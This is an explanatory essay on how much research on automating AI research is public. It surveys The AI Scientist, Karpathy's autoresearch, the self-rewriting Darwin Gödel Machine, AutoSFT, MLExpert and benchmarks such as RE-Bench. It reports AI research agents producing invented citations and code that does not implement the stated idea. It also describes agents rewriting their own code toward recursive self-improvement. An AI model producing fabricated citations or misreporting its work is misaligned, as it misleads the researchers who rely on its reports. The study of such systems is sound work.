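# Published research on automating AI research, and what stays inside frontier labs

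## What delegating AI research means, and what counts as publishing it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better or safer. Researchers choose questions, design methods, build code and datasets, run experiments and judge the results. Until a few years ago, people did all of this themselves with the help of ordinary software. Language models now do some of the work, such as writing code, launching training runs and drafting papers, sometimes for hours without anyone stepping in. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They already use their own models to help build the next ones, and people disagree about how much of that know-how is public.

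They also disagree about what the term covers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, restricts AI R&D to work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. The wider sense is more useful for asking what is public, because the narrow one would leave out published safety research. One example is a project, described in Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety.

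### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To use it for research, developers wrap it in a program that acts on what it returns. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request to run a file, for example, the program runs the file, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits a result or the budget runs out. The program, which supplies the tools, memory and procedure, is called a scaffold, or harness. A research agent is a model that plans and acts over many steps in this way, with access to a code editor, a computer cluster and web search.

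Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, splits such a system into eight parts, ⟨A, O, C, α, S, π, ι, e⟩: the agents, the operations that exist, the channels between agents, the permissions that determine which agent may use which operation, the shared state, the control policy (who acts next, and when to stop), the way a run starts, and the evaluator that scores the outcome. Some designs depend on the distinction between operations and permissions. In a system called Glia, for example, the supervising agent has no permitted operations and works through a second agent, the researcher.

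Two groups can therefore start from the same model and get quite different research out of it. Akhbari complains that a claim such as "the multi-agent system did better" is ambiguous until one knows which part changed. Similarly, a lab that names the model it used but keeps the scaffold private reveals little about how the lab works.

### One small experiment, stage by stage

The US government's O*NET database breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its entries are too broad to describe a job at a frontier lab. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty narrower tasks in six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. Chan and colleagues use four stages in much the same order.

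A small example shows what handing over each stage would involve. An algorithm trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at every step. In the simplest case the rule is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. A learning-rate schedule sets η at each step t. A common schedule raises the rate briefly at the start and then lowers it along a smooth curve. Suppose a researcher suspects that a small model would train faster if the rate stayed level for most of the run and fell sharply at the end.

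Deciding means picking this question over others, such as whether cleaner data would help more. An agent in charge of this stage would read the literature, list candidate ideas and rank them. There is some evidence that models can do part of this. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, though choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with one.

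Designing the experiment mostly means making the comparison fair. Both schedules need the same model, data and number of steps. Each needs its own best peak learning rate, since a well-tuned new schedule will beat a poorly tuned baseline even if it is no better. Each also needs several runs from different random starting points, because the same code can give slightly different results. Someone must also choose the measure, such as the number of steps it takes to reach a given error on text the model has not seen. The final chart shows almost none of these choices, so a researcher who delegates them has to trust the agent or check them.

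Coding agents are best at building the experiment. Here that means writing a short function and some settings, though a bug that raises no error, such as a warm-up period that only one schedule gets, would spoil every later step. Running the experiment means launching the jobs, watching for crashes and restarting what fails. This is dull work with a small model, but a very large one calls for rules of thumb and interventions during the run, and Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI systems help with that work.

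The next step is analysis. Suppose the new schedule reaches the target in 9,000 steps and the old one needs 10,000, but repeat runs of either schedule differ by 800. An agent would need to judge whether the improvement is real or noise, whether to do more runs, and whether the gain comes from the shape of the schedule or just from a higher average rate. It would then write up the finding in a paper or a memo. Inside a company, the memo would probably end with a recommendation on whether to use the schedule for the next model.

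### Assistance, tasks and whole projects

A researcher who asks a chatbot for a learning-rate schedule function, reads the answer and pastes it in is getting assistance. Delegation starts when the researcher hands over a task, such as running two schedules five times at each of three peak learning rates and returning the curves, and then judges the results. A researcher can also delegate the whole project with an instruction such as "make this model cheaper to train", leaving the agent to come up with the schedule.

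Epoch AI's list comes with a scale from 0 to 5 that separates these cases reasonably well. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists, while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. True delegation begins somewhere between 3 and 4. Epoch AI says its ratings of current systems are quite subjective.

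Other papers use different scales, so a claim of "level 4 autonomy" means very little unless the scale is specified. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, assigns level 2 to an agent that carries out set stages of a project while people supply the hypothesis. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, assigns level 4, the top of its scale, to a broadly similar division of labour. At that level, the researcher brings the idea and a plan, the agent loops through implementing, testing and recording, and the researcher checks in occasionally to change priorities.

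A single number for a whole organisation also hides differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a fully open model for mathematics and search, rates each task in its developers' workflow on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, where an agent plans and iterates within objectives that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never rose above 3. The learning-rate schedule in the example experiment is part of learning-algorithm design. By the developers' own ratings, an agent would run that experiment more or less alone but contribute much less to thinking it up.

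Capability and autonomy are also distinct. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can require a person's approval at every step or at none while using the same model. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics. If autonomy is a design decision, these benchmarks measure what an agent could do if allowed, and are poor evidence of how much people have delegated to it.

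*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguishes between delegating the work itself, delegating review, where other agents check the code or watch for misbehaviour, and delegating decisions, such as which questions to pursue or whether to approve a costly training run. The report adds that company-wide averages can conceal a closed loop, because people may be involved in most of the work on average while agents lead every task in one line of research.

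Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. Delegating AI research requires much less. If an agent finds a better training schedule and the company trains its next model with it, AI has improved AI once. The process is recursive only if the new model is in turn better at finding improvements. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and conclude that existing studies show recursive improvement only in limited settings.

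### Verifiable tasks and open-ended research

A task is verifiable if a program can score the answer against a fixed measure, as with "Make this training script reach the target error in the least time." In open-ended research, such as "Find out why the late drop helps, and whether it would still help in a model a thousand times larger," whoever takes on the task has to choose the hypothesis, the method and the standard of success.

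Akhbari distinguishes the true quality of a piece of research, q, which nobody can compute, from e, the score that the system computes and tries to raise. In a verifiable task e follows q closely, but in open-ended research the two can differ widely. Some gap remains even in verifiable tasks, because an agent that tries fifty variants and reports the best may have found a lucky run. Akhbari uses the gap to separate two possible causes of the common complaint that research agents lack taste. An agent may propose few novel candidates, or its evaluator may misjudge them, and these faults need different fixes.

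Anthropic tests each new model on a task similar to the schedule example. Staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in eleven months. The safety project in the same post is harder to classify. Agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, but by the definition above, its method was open and its standard of success was closed. Many published demonstrations may be mixed in the same way.

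Public tests lean towards verifiable tasks because clean tasks are easier to write and grade. Toner and colleagues describe much real work as "messy", with vague specifications, a large context, other people involved and success that is hard to measure. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or setting strategy. By June, *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) had attempted one, with 27 percent of its tasks at a level that requires finding promising directions with minimal guidance. Grading such answers is still hard, because the worth of a new direction may take years to become clear.

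### Earlier history: from automated machine learning to language-model agents

I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. Practical automation began more modestly in the 2010s, with automated machine learning (AutoML) tools that searched for good values of the settings researchers otherwise tune by hand, such as the learning rate. Neural architecture search extended the idea to the layout of the network. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, trained one network to propose layouts for others and rewarded it based on the accuracy of each resulting network.

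In all such systems, people defined both the options and how they were scored. An AutoML tool of that period could have found the best peak rate for the new schedule and the best time to begin the drop, but it could not have noticed that the baseline was badly tuned. The work was fully verifiable, and much of it, including Google's, appeared at academic conferences.

From 2023, developers put language models into loops with tools, which widened the range of research tasks they could delegate to anything expressible in code or prose. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected the near-term gains to be in coding. In the same month, August 2024, the startup Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, an agent system meant to take research from idea to manuscript. Agents that edit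 whole files and run their own code became part of daily work at Anthropic in 2025.

### Three questions about what is public

The question whether research on delegating AI R&D is public, or stays inside the frontier labs, runs together three questions that have different answers.

Research on automating AI research is publicly available, and some of it comes from the labs. Some people outside the labs also automate their research. The *ZGCM-1* developers rated a workflow that they use, and *The Agentic Researcher* is a manual for anyone who wants to start. The labs publish much less about their own methods and results, which involve internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and Pistillo and colleagues add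 that each company reports by its own metrics.

These answers are easy to confuse. A university group may publish all the code for its scaffold without showing which scaffold a lab uses on its next model. If a lab publishes nothing, its methods may be years ahead of the public ones, or they may be the same methods run with more computing power.

### Grades of publicity

"Published" can mean several things as well.

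| Form | What outsiders receive | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Method and results, often with code | Referees, who seldom rerun the experiments |
| Preprint | The same kind of text, straight from the authors | Possibly nobody |
| Open code | Programs, sometimes with data or model weights | Anyone who cares to run them |
| Company post | Findings and totals of the company's choosing | The company |
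| System card | Test results for one model, usually at its release | The developer, at times with outside testers |
| Outside review under confidentiality | The reviewer's conclusions and part of the evidence | The reviewer |
| Nothing | Leaks and guesswork | Nobody |

The order is only a rough ranking, because a preprint with working code can be easier to check than a refereed paper without it. A release counts as full publication, whatever the venue, if it gives outsiders enough method, data or code to examine or repeat the work. For the schedule experiment, that would mean releasing the formula, the model size, the data, the settings for both schedules and the result of every run. If a company announced only that its agents had cut training time by a tenth, that would be a summary disclosure, meaning a selected finding without the material needed to check it.

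A lab can also publish a finding without disclosing that it delegated the research to AI. It might release the schedule with full code but never mention that an agent found it, or how, so readers would learn nothing about automated research. System cards leave a similar gap because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, such reports cover individual models at release, not how a company organises its research.

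Outside review is the hardest grade to place, because its value depends on what the reviewer saw and is allowed to repeat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of the section on automated R&D in a risk report by Anthropic. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to how Anthropic had summarised its evidence. Readers would not have learned this from a company post. Pistillo and colleagues report that the public version of a later, larger METR assessment of Anthropic left out most of the decisive evidence. Chan and colleagues think some secrecy of this sort is reasonable, and suggest that companies could share commercially sensitive figures with auditors or governments alone. Those figures would remain unpublished, even though someone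 outside the company had seen them.

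## The view that the work is public: research agents built in the open

On one view, working systems show that research on delegating AI R&D is already public. Anyone with one good graphics processor (GPU) and an account with a model provider can download a program that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes them up, and can read the instructions the program sends to the model. Universities, startups and individuals made these programs, and several released their code for reuse. If the know-how consists of prompts, loops and rules for keeping good results, the frontier labs have little left to keep secret.

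### The AI Scientist, from idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist is a joint project of Sakana AI, the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes two versions. One extends a code template that a person supplies, and the other starts without a template.

A run begins when the user names a subfield of machine learning. The language model proposes ideas in batches, each a variation on ideas in a growing archive, and gives every idea a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. In the template version, it also scores each idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature database Semantic Scholar, for up to ten rounds per idea, and drops ideas that look too similar to published work. The search can catch repeats, but only the model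 judges whether a new idea is worth testing.

In the template version, the starting code reproduces a simple training run, such as training a small neural network to predict the text of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using Aider, an open-source coding assistant, to change the code. If a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and tries to fix the bug, up to four times. Each experiment has a two-hour limit. After each result, the model writes notes in a journal, which it later uses to write the paper.

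The version without a template writes its own starting code and explores many attempts at once through a tree search. Each node is one attempt, with its plan, script, results, plots and a "buggy" or "non-buggy" label. The system repeatedly picks several nodes and makes a new attempt from each. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model compares the working nodes by their scores, training curves and plots, and the system tries to improve on the best one.

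The search has four stages, and the learning-rate experiment from the previous section fits them well. Stage one would produce a script that trains a small model in the ordinary way. Stage two would tune its settings, such as the peak learning rate, until training is stable on at least two datasets. Stage three, which runs until its computing budget is used up, would introduce the new schedule with its late drop. Stage four changes one component at a time, and might show whether the gain comes from the shape of the schedule or just from a higher average rate. To account for noise, some nodes repeat an earlier run with different random seeds, and others combine the repeats into means and standard deviations. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the attempt that the next stage starts from.

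The system writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from its notes and plots. It searches for related work in up to twenty rounds and writes a justification for every citation. A model that can read images checks the figures against their captions. The whole process takes the version without a template anywhere from several hours to more than fifteen. The code for both versions is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

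### The automated reviewer

The finished paper goes to an automated reviewer, a language model working from the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five independent reviews, and another call to the model combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, because ICLR publishes both its rejections and its acceptances. To compare it with human reviewers, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

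Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad papers:

balanced accuracy = ½ [(1 − share of bad papers accepted) + (1 − share of good papers rejected)]

"Good" and "bad" here only mean that the conference, or the other committee, accepted or rejected the paper.

| | Human committees | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
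|---|---|---|---|
| Bad papers accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |

The 2025 papers matter most, because the model cannot have seen the decisions on them during training. On those papers the reviewer matches the human figure of 66 percent, and Yamada and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as people do. But the two reach the same score through opposite errors. Human committees turned down about half of the good papers and let in few bad ones, while the automated reviewer turned down few good papers and let in about half of the bad ones. (The comparison is inexact anyway, as Yamada and colleagues point out, since the two conferences received different papers.)

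For a system that can produce papers in bulk, accepting bad work is probably a worse mistake than rejecting good work. The automated reviewer's leniency also affects another of the paper's findings. Papers from The AI Scientist score higher when the system uses a newer language model, and the trend is statistically strong, but the scores come from that same reviewer. The trend may well be real, because a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly. The claim that recent papers come close to the standard of a conference workshop depends more heavily on the reviewer's threshold for acceptance.

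### The peer-review test

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's manuscripts for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Workshops are smaller meetings within a conference and are easier to get into. This one, on deep learning ideas that had failed to work, accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. The conference leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones.

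One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45 percent of submissions. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because it had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-generated paper. The other two manuscripts did not meet the acceptance threshold. The team itself judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

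The team did not edit the manuscripts, but it kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three for their fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues defend this by noting that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others and at greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that an AI system wrote a paper that passed review, but it doesn't help estimate how often the system succeeds. At a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions, about two of three typical papers would be accepted, whereas only one of The AI Scientist's three was, even with people choosing its entries.

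The failures are public too. Yamada and colleagues list naive ideas, code that does not implement the intended idea, weak methods, duplicated figures and invented citations. Anyone trying to build a better system can start from that list as well as the code.

### Autoresearch: one file and one number

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, released a much simpler system, *autoresearch*, under the permissive MIT licence (Karpathy, 2026). It divides the work among three files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and nobody may change it. The second contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions, which the human researcher writes.

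The agent edits the training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and looks at a single score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved, discards it if not, and tries something else. If c is the current code, c′ the edited version and b the score, where lower is better, the rule is:

cₜ₊₁ = c′ if b(c′) < b(cₜ), and cₜ otherwise.

The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text that was not in its training data. Because the score is measured per byte, the agent can change the model's vocabulary without making the comparison unfair. The fixed time limit also keeps comparisons fair, since every model trains for five minutes regardless of its size. However, the agent therefore finds the best five-minute recipe for one particular machine, and Karpathy concedes that results from different machines are not comparable.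 The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The agent could try dozens of learning-rate schedules overnight, since each takes up only a few lines of the training file.

Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Some of the 20 may have been lucky runs, but when Karpathy applied them all to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 percent faster, which would be unlikely if all 20 were flukes. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same loop overnight on company data and reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments.

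Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that the older methods were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The critics are right that the loop of proposing and testing changes is old. But AutoML tools mostly generated their proposals through random variation or evolutionary search, whereas an agent can read a paper and form a hypothesis about what to try.

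Autoresearch is useful evidence for the view that the work is public because it is so simple. Karpathy predicted that every frontier lab would do the same, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas up to larger ones. He admitted that this is far more complex at a lab, whose training code is orders of magnitude longer than his 630 lines, but called the rest "just engineering". If he is right, labs are keeping the engineering private, but not the principle. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that he was joining the company to help launch a team that uses its model, Claude, to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its core knowledge. His original loop is still public, but Anthropic has no obligation to publish what he builds there.

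### The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, improves the agent itself, whereas Autoresearch improves only a small model. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was beneficial. In practice such proofs are impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool that seems certain to help a coding agent but may confuse the model inside it. They therefore test each rewrite instead.

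The process starts with one coding agent, a language model that can use a command line and a file editor. From then on, the system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the same steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high benchmark score raises an agent's chance, and having many offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
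3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, then more of them if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

The last step is the main difference from autoresearch, which discards changes that lower the score. A mediocre agent may have a feature that only becomes useful several generations later, and the archive keeps that feature available.

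After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to cope with long inputs and a form of peer review. Zhang and colleagues then tested two variants with parts removed, and both did worse. In one, the original agent rather than the improved ones wrote every modification. In the other, there was no archive, and each agent built on the latest version.

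The variant without self-modification is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because its weaker result suggests that the improved agents were better at writing the next improvement. But the recursion covers only part of the system. The language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini) and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they left this for later because such training is expensive. They also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at modifying itself, which is plausible since self-modification is a coding task too.

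The code is open, and the idea spread quickly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search relies on a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains another line of work, in which Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also modify the procedure that makes the modifications. This partly removes the fixed rules in the original.

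### Published papers and training data as raw material

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight agents that takes a recent AI paper and tries to beat its best result. The system comes from Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Academy, Peking University and the University of Science and Technology of China. Two agents find the code and data and turn the paper's main result into a target. Three more set up the software, watch for stalled runs and repair crashes. The other three propose changes, schedule the experiments and check for invalid gains, such as those caused by test data leaking into the training set. Li and colleagues report improved results for 105 papers, by almost 10 percent on average and in about five hours per paper.

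The papers came from eight leading conferences, but only those with public code and affordable experiments qualified. The 105 successes therefore come from papers that were fairly easy to rerun, and the success rate would probably be lower across AI research as a whole. The filter also shows how much the system depends on other researchers making their code public. Li and colleagues criticise autoresearch for giving the agent a single tidy file, when much of the effort in real research goes into getting other people's code to run.

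*AutoSFT*, by He, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua, the company ModelBest and several other universities, is closer to what a frontier lab does. It automates the choice of data for supervised fine-tuning, a later phase of training in which a language model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. The researchers started with a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It went through 33 versions of the dataset in eleven and a half hours, and the ninth was the best. In every version, the agent only changed how much of each category went into the mix. It never repaired a bad example or wrote a new one. Logs and other output filled its working memory so fast that the system had to compress the record ten times.

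He and colleagues then split the work among several agents. One runs the training jobs and reports back briefly. Four others examine the training data, the model's mistakes, the training curves and the history of earlier rounds, and each proposes a change. Another writes new examples for skills that the data hardly covers, and a lead agent makes the decisions. Giving the training jobs to a separate agent halved the number of times the lead agent's record had to be shortened. With the four analysts, the best score on an instruction-following test reached 67.1 after 30 rounds. A single agent reached 60.6 in the same number of rounds, and 62.4 after 50. The newly written examples added 3.4 points in a separate comparison. Every round trained the same small model from the same starting point, which makes the gains easier to attribute. The results show that a better division of labour can help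 a great deal even when the model being trained stays the same. The code is public.

Startups also build research agents, though not all of them do so in the open. FARS, from the startup Analemma, is a closed pipeline. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that it ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers while processing 11.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is 114 million tokens per paper. For comparison, they put the cost of a paper from The AI Scientist at roughly 15 dollars. FARS is evidence that a small company can automate the production of papers on a large scale, but it adds little to publicly available methods. Other builders include researchers at AMD and Johns Hopkins University (Agent Laboratory) and the startups Intology (Zochi), Weco (AIDE2) and Prime Intellect (an agent search on the small NanoGPT training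 code).

### How large the literature is

Several surveys of the field came out in 2026, and they define its scope differently. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, covers systems that mainly produce scholarly work such as papers, peer reviews and rebuttals. The team updates it regularly because the field moves faster than journals do.

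Kong and colleagues cover developments up to June 2026. They include a system or benchmark only if it serves at least one of eight stages of research, from finding an idea to publicising the paper. It must also be publicly accessible, if only as a preprint or code repository, and described in enough detail for critical analysis. Their reference list has more than 330 entries, although some are background reading or tools that do no research on their own.

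A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts only systems in which the agent, not a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. Ding and colleagues searched for work from 2023 to June 2026 and found 144 records, or 125 without duplicates. Many had matched a keyword by accident, such as papers on autonomous driving, and only 35 passed the screening. They read 26 of those in full, 24 of which describe a system that one can run, and recorded what each had released.

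| Released or disclosed | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person steps in | 21 |
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How the reported results were selected | 16 |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 |
| Any method of checking that an idea is new | 9 |

These figures partly support the public view. Twenty of the 24 systems come with code, so outsiders can study how most of them work, but only nine include the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a particular run. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still works, and one person did most of the classification. A second reader, using only abstracts, agreed on what had been released in 90 percent of a sample but on the level of autonomy in only half.

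They also examined nine systems that feed their results back into the next step. Seven, including both versions of The AI Scientist, respond to an internal score or an automated review. Only one, a materials-science platform older than language-model agents, relies on an independent check, using physical measurements to decide the next experiment. Kong and colleagues similarly conclude, from a broader sample, that AI systems can produce plausible research faster than anyone can establish that it is correct.

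Neither survey can show what share of all the work is public, because Kong and colleagues leave out closed systems about which too little is known, and Ding and colleagues searched only public databases. In a sample of public work, 83 percent of the systems release their code, but that figure is no evidence about systems outside the sample.

### Science in general, or AI research

A sceptic could object that much of this literature is about science in general, or academic publishing, and has little to do with building better AI. This is a good objection to the larger counts. Four of the eight stages in the survey by Kong and colleagues come after the experiments: writing the paper, reviewing it, answering the reviewers, and turning it into posters, slides and videos. A company can build a better model without doing any of these.

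The systems described above work on AI itself, so this is a weak objection to them. The AI Scientist does machine-learning research, autoresearch trains language models, AutoSFT chooses their training data, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, 19 from AI and machine learning and five from other fields for contrast.

The sceptic's narrower claim, that AI research includes many small studies of no use to a frontier lab, is harder to answer. One of The AI Scientist's workshop manuscripts, for example, used a dataset of crop pests and diseases. Autoresearch and AutoSFT are used to study the sort of question a lab would ask, but with very small models; the AutoSFT pilot used one with 1.7 billion parameters. A lab needs to know whether an improvement still works in a model many times larger, and few open groups can afford to test that. The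 public systems do deal with AI research, but mostly at a scale where a mistake wastes minutes or hours of computing.

### Whose models do the work

The other common objection is that the open systems are only partly open, because the model they run on usually belongs to a frontier lab.

| System with public code | Models it ran on | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, without a template | OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Yamada and colleagues |
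| autoresearch | Any coding agent, such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex | Karpathy |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini | Zhang and colleagues |
| AutoSFT, single-agent pilot | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | He and colleagues |

Research agents built in the open depend on the labs' models. If the papers The AI Scientist writes improve whenever a newer model comes out, then some of the progress in open research agents is progress at the labs, which outsiders get through a paid service. The labs decide which models to sell, to whom, and for how long. Even if a group publishes all its code, its experiment may become impossible to repeat once the provider retires the model.

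The know-how for building research agents can be public even when a company supplies the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without changing its models, so the whole gain came from code that anyone can read. Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped when they ran the agent with other models, so the method does not belong to the company that supplies one of them.

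Outsiders can also train a model to do AI research. For *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) at East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory started with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They turned old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model, into practice tasks. The model learned first from recorded examples of good work and then by trial and error. After each experiment, it received a reward for all its decisions since the previous experiment: −1.0 if its own actions had caused an error, −0.6 if there was nothing to score, about −0.4 for a valid entry below medal standard, about 1.0 for bronze or silver, and about 2.0 for gold. The reward rose by 0.2 if the entry was better than the last valid one and fell by 0.2 if it was worse.

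The model's medal rate on 22 test competitions rose from 37.9 to 72.7 percent. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.3 percent, a lead of about one competition. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, two larger Chinese models with downloadable weights, matched MLExpert. The scaffold mattered about as much as these differences between models. In a general-purpose coding scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped to 72.7 percent and MLExpert to 69.7, while GLM-5.3 rose to 77.3.

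An outside group no longer needs a frontier lab's model to get close to a frontier lab's result on Kaggle competitions, and Du and colleagues have published much of the training method. But a Kaggle competition supplies the question, the data and the measure of success. The result therefore covers building and tuning, where public agents were already strongest. It doesn't show how much outsiders depend on the labs' models when they have to choose the question themselves.

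## What universities, nonprofits and government institutes have published

Organisations that do not train frontier models have also developed ways to measure how much AI research an agent can do. Some of their benchmarks go beyond Kaggle competitions, and an agent has to turn a raw language model into an assistant or invent a better algorithm. Other researchers have asked what tasks make up AI research, and whether automating them would make progress self-reinforcing. Much of this work is public, including the code and the individual scores.

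### RE-Bench: agents and experts on the same clock

In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. A program scores each answer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as comparing agents with human experts who are given the same amount of time on the same problem.

The human scores make the agents' scores easier to interpret. If an agent makes a training script 30 percent faster, that could be remarkable or routine for a good engineer. A short time limit probably favours the agent, because it can launch its first experiments while the expert is still reading the code. Experts who spend the first two hours understanding the problem may still be improving their answer in the eighth. A claim that AI beats experts at research engineering therefore means little unless it states the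 time limit.

METR researchers later combined RE-Bench with other timed tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Toner and colleagues find this measure unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because it has risen along a fairly uniform trend. But METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its chart already included a model at that limit, which is two working days, while a research project can take months.

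### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train a language model on their own. Post-training turns a pretrained model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, into a useful assistant. Most of the team works at the University of Tübingen and neighbouring research institutes in Germany. The paper appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

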